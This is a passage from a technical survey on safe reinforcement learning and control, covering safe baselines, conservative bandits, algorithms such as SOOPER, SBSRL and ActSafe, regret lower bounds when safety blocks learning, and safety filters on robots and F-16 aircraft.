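Knowing a safe policy therefore doesn't improve the rate at which regret grows, but it does keep the learner safe at the beginning, when it has the least information. Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that such a policy is known, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint, such as a robot staying at its charging station. For driving, Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller with strict speed limits as the safe policy.

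### What "zero violation" means

OptPess-LP limits only each policy's expected cost, so a single trip may still exceed the limit. If blockages are independent, about 8% of the cautious policy's trips have two or more blockages.

S-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, also starts from a known strictly safe policy, but it explores from the first episode by choosing at random between that policy and an untested one. In the robot example, an untested policy could block someone on all five steps. If the algorithm picks it with probability 1/9 and the cautious policy with probability 8/9, the expected cost is 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, which is exactly the limit. An algorithm with "zero violation" could therefore have an 11% chance of using an untested policy on the first trip. That risk may be acceptable when the possible harm is a blocked corridor, but not when it is a crash.

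The designer can make the guarantee stricter by lowering the limit. If τ = 0.01, the chance of any blockage on a given trip is at most 1%. But the slack is then at most 0.01, even for a policy that never blocks anyone. Reducing the slack from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the first term of the regret bound by 50 and the second by 2,500. The opening phase of OptPess-LP would then last more than 20 billion trips.

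Even an agent described as having "zero constraint violations" may break its constraints early in learning, as Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021) warn in a footnote to *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*. Their method tightens the constraints at first and relaxes them as the model improves. The learner doesn't have to know a strictly safe policy, but one must exist whose slack is above a stated threshold. The threshold is lower if the designer knows the method will run for at least some long period. The method's average violation over T steps shrinks like 1/T, which allows a constant total violation.

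### A floor on performance

A company testing new advertisements worries mainly about losing too much revenue during the tests, and it can use an old advertisement that works as a baseline. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and several options whose average rewards are unknown. Earlier work required revenue to reach the baseline only at one fixed date. Wu and colleagues required it to stay above the baseline throughout, and proved that their algorithm for random rewards is almost optimal.

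In the usual version, the learner's total reward must always be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. Running the baseline builds up a surplus above this floor, which the learner can risk on experiments. Suppose the old advertisement earns 1 a day and α = 10%. On the first day, the company can't risk an advertisement that might earn nothing. After nine days with the old one, it has earned 9, which is also the floor for ten days, so it can take that risk on the tenth day.

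The savings also allow a long run of failures. After 10,000 days with the old advertisement, the company could earn nothing for 1,111 days in a row without falling below the floor. This rule makes sense for revenue, where past profits offset later losses, but it would be a poor one for preventing accidents.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) closes this loophole by setting a separate floor for every round, so extra reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a later shortfall. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) changes a different part of the rule, applying the floor to the reward the learner actually receives in each run rather than to the expected reward, as earlier work had done. The paper recommends this for health care and investment, where people can't tolerate larger losses than the baseline's.

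The baseline's reward may also be unknown. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends its algorithm to this case, and points out that years of records from the baseline may provide a lot of information about the baseline and little about anything else. In its model, each option has several features, and the reward depends on an unknown weight for each feature. Data from one policy may determine only some combinations of the weights. The same difficulty arises in feedback control when the data depend on a and b only through a − 1.2b.

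*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to problems with many states. Its algorithm, CUCRL2, plans with an optimistic model and checks whether the floor would still hold if the resulting policy did badly. If not, it runs the baseline instead and learns from that data. With high probability, the floor holds at every step, and the time spent on the baseline grows more slowly than the total time. The extra regret from caution is mainly the time spent on the baseline multiplied by how much worse the baseline is than the best policy, so a good baseline keeps this regret small.

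A floor and a CMDP constraint serve different purposes. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that conservative exploration restricts the learning algorithm, while a CMDP restricts which policy counts as optimal and may involve quantities unrelated to reward. The floor no longer matters once a conservative learner has found the best policy, but a safety limit may apply permanently and rule out the policy with the highest reward.

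### Baselines from simulators and old data

The theorems for OptPess-LP apply only to a small, finite set of states, and they don't cover how to obtain the safe policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) addresses both problems with an algorithm called SOOPER. Another learning method first trains the baseline, or "prior policy", in a simulator or on recorded data. This training must be cautious enough that the policy meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. An engineer with a simulator could define these models by bounding how far the simulator's predictions may be from reality.

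SOOPER works with continuous states and actions. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the algorithm adds two numbers:

- the safety cost the system has already incurred in this episode;
- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes the proposed action and follows the prior policy from then on.

If the cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate of future cost is below the budget d, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10 and the system has already incurred a cost of 4. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 is acceptable, but one with a future cost of 7 isn't. (The actual rule discounts later costs by a factor γ per step.) This is a safety filter for a cost budget, with the prior policy as its fallback.

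Finding the worst plausible model at every step would take too much computation. SOOPER instead predicts the future with its average model and adds a penalty for every step where the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty gives an upper bound on the worst case.

The learner improves its policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the switching rule would call in the prior policy, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 20 and the learner could safely earn 35 by continuing, training favors a route that doesn't trigger the switch. The planning problem then has no separate safety constraint, so standard RL methods can solve it.

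The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Many earlier methods first explored without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of safe policies, before learning the task. SOOPER explores and learns the task at the same time, so its theorem can bound the reward lost during learning as well as at the end.

### What the SOOPER theorems require

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. The model's error estimates must also be reliable, and the prior policy must be safe under every initial model. Most of these assumptions are standard for Gaussian processes, including the norm bound, which engineers find hard to justify.

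The second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes to order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much information the data could provide. This bound guarantees that the average regret per episode goes to zero, but only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Very smooth dynamics meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

The proof also requires the prior policy to act with some randomness. If its actions have standard deviation σ around their usual value, and the largest difference between two possible actions is D, the bound contains a factor of exp(D²/(2σ²)). For a single control that ranges from −1 to 1, this factor is about 3,000 when σ = 0.5 and about 10^87 when σ = 0.1. A prior policy that barely varies its actions may be perfectly safe, but the bound is then so loose that it is of little use for predicting how fast the learner will improve.

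Wendl and colleagues tested a version that replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. The theorems apply to this version only if that disagreement reliably indicates the model's errors.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under inaccurate dynamics and then let SOOPER continue learning under the correct ones. The race car's training model, for example, left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in every task, and it matched or outperformed each competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when the experimenters added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although this noise doesn't fit the theorem's assumption.

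The next experiment used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while keeping the average cost within the limit throughout. It also safely improved on a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

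The experiments, like the theorems, concern average cost. In simulation, each cost figure was usually averaged over 128 trajectories. On the real car, the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without resets to future work.

One experiment with SOOPER separates two benefits of a prior policy, as a safe fallback and as a starting point for learning. A simulated robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one its prior had trained on. Learners that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, whether their fallback was the prior or a hand-written braking policy. When the learner's own policy started as a copy of the prior, the braking fallback kept it within the cost limit and it did learn, but more slowly than SOOPER, which used the prior as both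 starting point and fallback. Those two learners also used different algorithms, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference. To learn quickly in this task, the learner needed the prior's knowledge of how to do the job as well as a fallback.

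## When safety prevents the controller from learning enough

A known safe policy lets a learner start without breaking a limit, but the learner may never find anything better. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives a simple example of a safe learner that gets stuck. In each round, the learner chooses an action and receives a noisy measurement of that action's safety value, which must never exceed zero. The model has no dynamics, so an action doesn't affect later rounds.

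In the example, an action is a vector v and its safety value is f·v, where the vector f is unknown. At first, the learner knows only that v = 0 is safe. Since f·0 is zero for every f, measuring the safety of this action gives only noise, and repeating it reveals nothing about f. Every other action is unsafe for some possible f, so the learner has to stay at zero. If the best safe action would earn 0.3 more per round, the learner loses 300 over 1,000 rounds.

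A set of safe actions is a dead end if the learner couldn't certify any action outside it, even knowing the exact safety value of every action inside. The general result is that if the best action in such a set is worse than the best safe action by c per round, any learner that must be safe in every round has regret of at least c·T over T rounds. A better estimator would not help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows the safety values in the set exactly. The same obstacle arose with SafeOpt when an unsafe stretch separated two safe regions. For linear systems without disturbances, the linear programme of Ahmadi and colleagues can detect it.

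The learner can avoid this problem if it knows that small actions in every direction are safe. Suppose the constraint is f·v ≤ b and the learner knows that every action of length up to b is safe. For linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo prove a regret bound of order (n/b)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions, so halving b doubles the bound. Their algorithm picks a promising action that may be safe and shrinks it towards zero until it is certainly safe. The smaller action points in the same direction, so measuring its safety also gives information about the original action.

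### Evidence that comes too late

In a system with dynamics, an experiment can also use up safety margin that later experiments need. Saligrama studies a learner that can't yet tell a favourable model from a dangerous one. "Commitment" is the first action after which the learner could no longer keep the system safe if the dangerous model were true.

In the earlier braking example, the car commits if it continues at 10 m/s when it is 12.5 m from the obstacle, because weak brakes could no longer stop it in time. A brake test after that point may reveal that the brakes are weak, but the car will hit the obstacle anyway. The learner therefore needs enough evidence before it commits, and that evidence can't include the result of the committing action.

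Saligrama measures this evidence with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two models. Each record of measurements has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the favourable model divided by its probability under the dangerous one. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio when the favourable model is true, measured in nats. A ratio of a million corresponds to 13.8 nats, and a ratio of 1.65 to 0.5 nats. The pre-commitment information I is the most evidence that any safe controller can collect before committing.

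Let G be the extra reward that is available only after commitment, and let α be the highest probability with which a safe controller may commit when the dangerous model is true. If the favourable model is true, then

regret ≥ G·(½·e^(−I) − α) − ζ,

where ζ is a small correction for runs that break a limit. A safe controller must almost never commit under the dangerous model. If its evidence barely distinguishes the two models, it will behave similarly under both, so it must often hold back under the favourable model too. Each time it does, it gives up G.

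The same theorem covers hard and high-probability safety, and the safety requirement affects its bound only through α and the correction ζ. In Saligrama's examples, committing under the dangerous model always leads to a violation, so α is zero under hard safety and at most δ, the permitted risk for the whole run, under high-probability safety.

### A device with a heat budget

Suppose a device runs for T = 1,000 rounds. In each round the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The device starts with a thermal margin of 1, which falls by θu² per round and never recovers. A healthy device has θ = 0 and a worn one has θ = 1. After each command, the controller measures θu plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The margin must not drop below zero, and the permitted risk of this happening is 1/T², or one in a million.

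If the device were known to be healthy, the controller would run it at full power and earn 1,000. A controller that has to allow for a worn device must keep the sum of its squared commands to at most 1. Its best strategy is to give a command of about 0.032 in every round, which earns a total of about 32.

A command u provides u²/2 nats of evidence and would use up u² of a worn device's margin. Using the whole margin therefore provides at most 0.5 nats, whether the controller issues one full command or a thousand tiny ones. A single measurement can provide the same amount when the two possible averages are one standard deviation apart. The lower bound on regret stays positive until the evidence reaches 2·ln(1,000) − ln 2, or about 13.1 nats. That would take more than 26 full commands, but a worn device can survive only one.

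The extra reward G is about 968, and ½·e^(−0.5) is about 0.303, so the regret is at least about 294. This formula is a simplified version of Saligrama's theorem. The exact version implies that the controller must hold back on a healthy device at least 95% of the time, which raises the minimum regret to about 919. Under hard safety, the regret is at least 968, because the controller can never commit when normally distributed noise keeps the data from completely ruling out a worn device. Accepting a 1% risk of overheating instead of one in a million still leaves a regret of at least about 740.

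A longer run makes the problem worse. Over a million rounds, the threshold rises to about 27 nats while the available evidence stays at 0.5, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The loss is smaller if a healthy device also wears out, but more slowly. With θ = 0.25 for the healthy device, an informed controller would earn about 63 over 1,000 rounds and the cautious one 32. This gap grows like √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero, although the learner still can't close a fixed share of the gap.

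### When the safe action is also the experiment

Saligrama also describes a learner that succeeds. A vehicle starts each trip at a fixed distance from a wall, chooses its initial speed, which is also its reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. The stop that keeps the vehicle safe also gives a noisy measurement of the braking strength. The vehicle then returns to the start, and no trip uses up anything that the next one needs.

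The controller chooses the fastest speed that would be safe if the braking strength were at the lower end of its confidence interval, which holds at all times simultaneously. In the simulation, the strength could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 and was actually 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, and there were 5,000 trips. A controller that always allowed for the weakest brakes would start every trip at a speed of 1, while one that knew the true strength would start at 1.41. With Saligrama's interval, the learner typically reaches about 1.27 after 100 stops and 1.37 after 1,000. Its regret is at most of order √(T·log T), and its risk of ever hitting the wall is at most 1/T².

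The learner needs the confidence interval even when it has plenty of data. If it used its best estimate, that estimate would be too high half the time, so the next trip would have a 50% chance of hitting the wall, however many stops the vehicle had already made. More data would reduce the size of the overshoots but not their frequency. By the 101st trip, the chance of at least one collision would be about 94%.

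Saligrama's proof of success assumes that only one number is unknown and that the designer knows which direction is the cautious one. It also requires the system to return to a common state after each experiment.

### Linear systems that stay informative

In a 2021 paper, Li and colleagues prove that a controller can learn safely without resets in the constrained linear quadratic regulator problem, which Dean and colleagues had solved offline. They compare their learner with the best safe linear feedback law for the true system. They assume that the designer knows one law that stabilises every candidate system, and that some linear law satisfies the limits with a margin. The disturbances must be bounded but also vary enough in every direction to keep the data informative.

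Their algorithm works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. In the first part of each episode, it adds small random probes to the input while staying safe under every plausible model. It then updates the model, removes the probes and uses a better policy for the rest of the episode. It changes policies gradually, because an abrupt switch between two safe policies can push the state past a limit while the state still reflects the old policy. Since the system is stable, the effect of each probe dies away and the controller can probe again. With high probability, the state stays within its limits throughout the run.

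The regret over T steps is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains this rate. Exploring for n steps adds regret proportional to n and leaves a model error proportional to 1/√n. The controller has to keep a distance from the limits proportional to this error, which adds about T/√n over the run. The total, n + T/√n, is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). Without safety limits, a small error in the controller adds regret per step proportional only to the square of the error, because the objective is nearly flat around its minimum. The total is then n + T/n, which has a minimum of order √T. If the constants were equal, safety would raise the regret over a million steps from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

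Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that safety limits can also speed up learning. Their system has one state variable and one input, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), where a and b are unknown. As an earlier example showed, data collected under u = −1.2x reveal only the combination a − 1.2b. A safety limit can force the controller to depart from this rule, which makes it possible to estimate a and b separately.

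Suppose a = 1.5, b = 1, and the average next state must not exceed 0.3. At x = 1, the rule gives an input of −1.2 and an average next state of exactly 0.3. At x = 2, the rule's input of −2.4 would give an average next state of 0.6, so the controller has to use −2.7 instead. The first case provides information about a − 1.2b and the second about 2a − 2.7b, which together determine a and b. The controller learns both by obeying the limit, without adding any probes, which Schiffer and Janson call "free exploration". If the noise is large enough to push the state into this region regularly, the regret is of order √T. For other sub-Gaussian noise, their bound is T^(2/3).

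A sequel by Schiffer and Janson (2025) removes the requirement for large noise. It compares the learner with truncated linear controllers, which follow a linear rule except where it would break the safety limit. If the limit often affects the best such controller, the learner gets free exploration, and if it rarely does, the problem is almost the same as one without safety limits, for which √T regret was already possible. Very loose limits make the two problems identical, so no algorithm can improve on √T in general.

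*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) proves √T regret for systems with many variables and normally distributed noise. Its algorithm computes an optimistic policy and mixes it with a known safe one until it can verify that the mixture is safe. Sridharan and Yoo similarly shrink an action towards zero.

| Result | State variables | Noise | Safety requirement | Regret |
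|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any number | Bounded | The state stays within its limits for the whole run, with high probability | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | One | Sub-Gaussian and large enough | The average next state stays within its limits for the whole run, with high probability | √T |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | One | Any sub-Gaussian | The average next state stays within its limits for the whole run, with high probability | √T |
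| Hutchinson and colleagues | Any number | Normal | Each limit holds at each step with probability at least 1 − δ | √T |

The faster rates come with weaker safety requirements. Schiffer and Janson place a limit on the average state. Noise can still push the actual state past that limit, so the designer has to set it far enough inside the true limit. Hutchinson and colleagues control the risk at each step rather than over the whole run.

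### Why another linear system defeats the learner

A linear system with a quadratic cost can also make safe learning impossible. In one of Saligrama's examples, a constant push drives the state away from zero, and the controller can counteract it with an input p. A second input, q, doesn't affect the state. One of the two inputs drains a hidden safety margin that never recovers, but the controller doesn't know which. A noisy sensor measures how much of the draining input the controller is using.

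Suppose half the state carries over from one step to the next, the push is 1, and the cost at each step is x² + p² + q². Without any input, the state settles at 2 and the cost is 4 per step. A controller that knows p is harmless can cancel the push at a cost of 1 per step. If the margin, the largest input and the sensor noise are all 1, the theorem implies that a safe learner's long-run regret is at least about 0.55 per step. The controller measures the state perfectly, but these measurements don't show which input is reducing the margin.

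The successful learners can repeat an informative experiment as often as they need to. In Li and colleagues' work, the stable system recovers from each probe, and in the braking example, the vehicle returns to its starting point. In the heat-budget example and the two-input system, each useful experiment permanently uses up some of the margin.

A learner with little pre-commitment information must lose performance, but having plenty of it doesn't prove that the learner can succeed. Saligrama warns that different alternatives may require different experiments, and there may be no single safe policy that can carry out all of them. A controller may also know which behaviour is best and still have no safe way to reach it.

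### Allowing some violations

The learner does better if it is allowed some unsafe actions. Sridharan and Yoo show that it can then try any action that may be safe and learn from its mistakes. With linear constraints, the total violation over T rounds grows roughly like √T, even when the learner starts with zero as its only known safe action. In this total, safe rounds can offset unsafe ones.

In *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2022) count only the amount by which each round exceeds the limit, as Stradi and colleagues do. According to Saligrama, near-optimal learning is possible in their setting because the learner is allowed a limited amount of violation, so it can run experiments at the edge of the safe region that a strict safety requirement forbids. OptPess-LP allows similar experimentation because it limits only the expected cost.

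In the heat-budget example, 28 full commands would provide 14 nats, enough to pass the 13.1 threshold, but would take a worn device 27 units past its thermal limit. An owner could reasonably accept this if overheating only shortened the device's life a little, but not if it started a fire.

A budget may not help if each violation causes a very large loss. Saligrama points out that the lower bound still applies when the limit is on the average loss in the worst cases, provided that commitment causes a large enough loss under the dangerous model. For example, if overheating causes a loss of at least 100 and this average must stay below 0.01, the probability of overheating can be at most one in 10,000. The learner then faces almost the same restriction as under high-probability safety.

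### What a baseline can and cannot repair

The learner in the heat-budget example already has a safe baseline, which is to set every command to zero. This uses no margin under either model, but the measurements then contain only noise. The more productive baseline of 0.032 per round earns about 32 and provides only 0.5 nats of information over the whole run. A better baseline can't raise that limit, because every safe controller has the same margin.

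A baseline controller helps learning when the system can recover. Li and colleagues rely on a stabilising law for this, and Schiffer and Janson start exploring with a known safe controller.

If the device cooled down enough to regain 0.1 units of margin per round, the controller could keep testing it. After t rounds it could have gathered up to (1 + 0.1t)/2 nats of evidence, which reaches 13.8 after about 266 rounds. Saligrama describes a controller that waits until the data favour a healthy device by a factor of T², here a million, and then switches to full power. If the device is worn, the chance that the controller ever switches is at most one in a million. With a healthy device, it would typically have more than 700 of the 1,000 rounds left to run at full power.

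A sensor that measured the remaining margin directly, with the same noise, would help even if the margin never recovered. A single command of about 0.71 would leave a healthy device with a margin of 1 and a worn one with 0.5. The controller could then set the command to zero and keep measuring. Each measurement would add 0.125 nats without using any more margin, so the controller would have 13.8 nats after about 110 rounds.

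When neither change is possible, the learner may still be able to rule out some dangers. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components had a fault, and the learner could inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before the fault became dangerous. It then had to divide its protective effort among the components it hadn't cleared. With none of the eight cleared, the average reward was 0.157 per round, compared with 1 for a controller that knew where the fault was. The learner narrowed the possible locations to 3.6 components on average, which raised the average reward to 0.389. It narrowed them to one in only 10.6% of runs.

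## What experiments and deployed systems show

Researchers usually have to simplify an algorithm before it can run on a real machine, and the simplified version may no longer satisfy the assumptions of the original's safety proof. Experiments can show whether it still behaves well, but few include enough runs to measure a small risk of failure.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, presents a theorem, simulations and a trial on a real robot. Its algorithm, SBSRL, learns in separate episodes and must keep the expected safety cost of every policy within a bound. It checks each policy against a limited number of randomly drawn plausible models rather than all of them.

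### Testing each policy on sampled models

The designer supplies a rough model of the system and a Gaussian process that describes how far the true dynamics may be from it. Before learning starts, SBSRL draws M possible versions of the dynamics from this process. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably very close to the true dynamics. Nobody knows which one, so every policy must meet the cost limit under all M versions, with a margin for the small difference that remains between the closest version and the true dynamics.

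After each episode, SBSRL updates its confidence intervals and moves any sampled model's prediction that falls outside its interval to the nearest end. If the intervals are correct, this can only bring the models closer to the truth. The guarantee can fail if no sampled model is close to the truth or if the confidence intervals are wrong. Each of these has probability at most δ, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

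SBSRL also requires each policy to visit states where the model is uncertain enough. If the policy with the highest predicted reward does so, the algorithm runs that policy. Exploration ends when no policy that passes the safety check would be informative enough. With the same probability, this happens after finitely many episodes, and the final policy's reward is within ε of the best that the algorithm could safely reach.

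For a system with four state variables, a norm limit of B = 2 and δ = 5%, the theorem requires more than 8,900 models. Suppose also that an episode has 50 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. To keep the safety margin down to 1, one of the models would have to match each component of the true dynamics to within 0.00002.

The simulations used 30 random models. For a 95% probability that at least one was close, each would need about a 10% chance of being close. In the four-variable example, the minimum chance guaranteed by the formula is less than 0.04%. The simulations therefore test whether far fewer models than the formula requires are enough in practice.

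### Results in simulation and on a race car

In simulation, SBSRL had to swing a pendulum upright and, in a separate task, a pole attached to a moving cart. The safety cost depended on the pendulum's speed in the first task and the cart's position in the second. SBSRL started the cart task with recorded data but needed none for the pendulum. Over five random seeds, it kept the cost within the limit in every episode and achieved nearly the best possible reward. A version that planned with only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks, which is good evidence that allowing for model errors prevents violations.

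In the main simulations, the algorithm drew a new random error at every predicted step instead of following 30 fixed models, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers also tested fixed models, as in the theorem, and again saw no violations. A third version, which drew new models after each episode, exceeded the limit in the cart task. Its worst trajectory exceeded the limit by an average of 0.025 across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.057. These figures would result if one seed exceeded the limit by about 0.13 and the other four stayed within it. All three versions used an optimiser that penalised predicted violations but didn't forbid them, so correct confidence intervals alone would not have ensured safety.

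For larger problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems don't cover. They ran it 25 times on each standard benchmark task, with five seeds for each of five starting models. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training and earned more reward than the competing safe methods.

The robot trial used the same race-car task as SOOPER, in which the car must reach a goal behind some tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 measurements, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 a second. SBSRL trained its initial models on these data and then learned on the real car for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It earned more reward than the policy it started from, and its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that ignored the disagreement between the networks had higher costs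 during training.

As with SOOPER, light contact with the tyres added little to the safety cost, and the budget of 15 allowed for it. The trial therefore shows that the car could learn without hitting the tyres hard on average, but not that it avoided them. The car also had to return to the start after each episode, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult to arrange in practice.

### Exploring first and earning reward later

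An earlier algorithm, *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), starts with a set of policies already known to be safe and learns in two stages. In the first stage, it ignores the task's reward and runs whichever safe policy should visit the most uncertain states. The new data let it certify more policies as safe. In the second stage, it searches for the highest reward among the policies it classifies as safe.

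The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost meets the limit in every episode. After enough exploration, the reward is also close to the best achievable. But the required number of exploratory episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

In the experiments, As and colleagues used only ten exploratory episodes for the pendulum and cart. ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while learning, whereas an explorer without safety limits and a version of ActSafe that relied on the average model both did. Avoiding these penalties lowered ActSafe's final reward.

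A neural-network version of ActSafe controlled simulated robots using camera images. The researchers let the robots collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring them to be safe. This was less than 5% of the total data, but it covered the period when the models were least reliable. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the competing methods over ten seeds and earned slightly less reward than one of them. In separate, harder tasks, where a robot earned a reward only at its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

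The warm-up period takes the place of a safe baseline. On a physical robot, someone would have to supervise those 200,000 steps in a place where mistakes would do little harm, or get the initial data another way.

### How much a clean record proves

If a controller's true failure rate were 1% per run, the chance of it completing 300 independent runs without a violation would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An engineer who observes 300 such runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just below that. In general, n runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The earlier figure of three billion flight hours for commercial aviation comes from the same calculation.

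Safety tests of a learning controller often need to count whole learning processes, not individual episodes. Suppose one learner in ten starts with a model bad enough to cause an accident, and the rest never have one. An engineer who watches a single learner for 300 episodes has a 90% chance of seeing no accident. The episodes aren't independent, because they all depend on the same initial model. To rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence, the engineer would need to test 29 separate learners and see no accidents.

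The table applies this reasoning to the numbers of learning runs in these experiments, using the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate when there are few runs.

| Separate learning runs, if all were clean | Highest failure rate compatible with them | Where this number of runs occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | SBSRL on the race car |
| 5 | 45% | SBSRL on the simulated pendulum and cart |
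| 10 | 26% | ActSafe with camera images |
| 25 | 11% | SBSRL on each neural-network benchmark |

Even 25 runs without a safety violation are too few to confirm a theorem that allows a 10% risk of one. Small experiments are more useful for comparing two versions of an algorithm, because frequent failures show up within a few runs.

Many of these runs aren't strictly free of safety violations either, because benchmarks usually measure average cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, sets a cost limit of 25 in every task from the Bullet Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems. If the cost counts unsafe steps, a policy can spend 25 steps of every episode outside the safe set and still pass.

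Researchers can collect much longer records after training. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports 5,000 test episodes in which the trained policy never broke a hard limit. If the episodes were independent, the failure rate under those test conditions was probably below 0.06% per episode. But the policy had stopped learning by then, so the tests did not measure violations during training. The same policy exceeded a soft limit on the speed of the robot's body 11.58% of the time, so whether its record is clean depends on which limits the researchers count.

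### Filters on real robots

Hardware trials of safe reinforcement learning often involve no learning on the robot itself. Mestres and colleagues, for example, trained their humanoid and drone in simulation and did no further training on the hardware. Such trials can show whether a policy or safety filter works on a physical robot, but not whether the robot could have learned safely.

Filters don't always work as well as the theory suggests. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) added a filter based on control barrier functions to policies after training. The filter is meant to limit the position, speed and torque of each joint and prevent collisions. It eliminated violations on a robot arm, but on a real humanoid it only reduced them from 10.04 to 0.80 per second.

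The filter was still useful because the robot ran for longer under aggressive speed commands before a violated limit forced it to shut down.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues applied Simplex to two machines whose main controllers were neural networks trained in simulation (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). The monitor and fallback controller ran on the same computer as the neural network but in a separate virtual machine, so a software fault or cyberattack on the neural network's side was less likely to disable them.

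The first machine was a pendulum balancing upright on a rotating arm. The researchers calculated a region of states from which a linear controller could restore its balance. The monitor scored each state from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of this region. It switched to the linear controller when the score reached 1 and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. In the run they describe in detail, a push caused the network to lose control, and the linear controller recovered the balance.

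The monitor also switched if the network's output came too late. This was a realistic concern because the network had 4 milliseconds to respond and sometimes took 3.98.

To guarantee stability, the monitor would have to predict the next state, since one bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time. They considered the risk small because their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated the linear controller from points along the edge of the region, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found no failures. They acknowledge that sampling points this way can't provide an absolute guarantee.

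The second machine was a rover that drove a 20-metre course through corridors. Its fallback limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s closer to it, and stopped the rover if it came closer still. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. In another test, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The fallback slowed the rover at the bends, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

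That second test went beyond what the researchers had designed the side zones for. They had assumed that the network would never request more than 1 m/s, so they kept the zones small to avoid unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. The successful run is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rover would always avoid the walls. The study describes individual runs and gives no failure rates. The researchers suggest that the same architecture could let a network train directly on a physical machine, but they did not test this.

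### A backup manoeuvre on fighter aircraft

Deployed systems have much longer records than laboratory robots, but mostly with main controllers that don't learn. Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The aviation website Fighter Sweep explains that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and takes over and pulls the aircraft up if a collision is imminent. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

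The automatic response matters because pilots can lose consciousness during high-speed manoeuvres. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out in an F-16 and survived because the system carried out its recovery manoeuvre.

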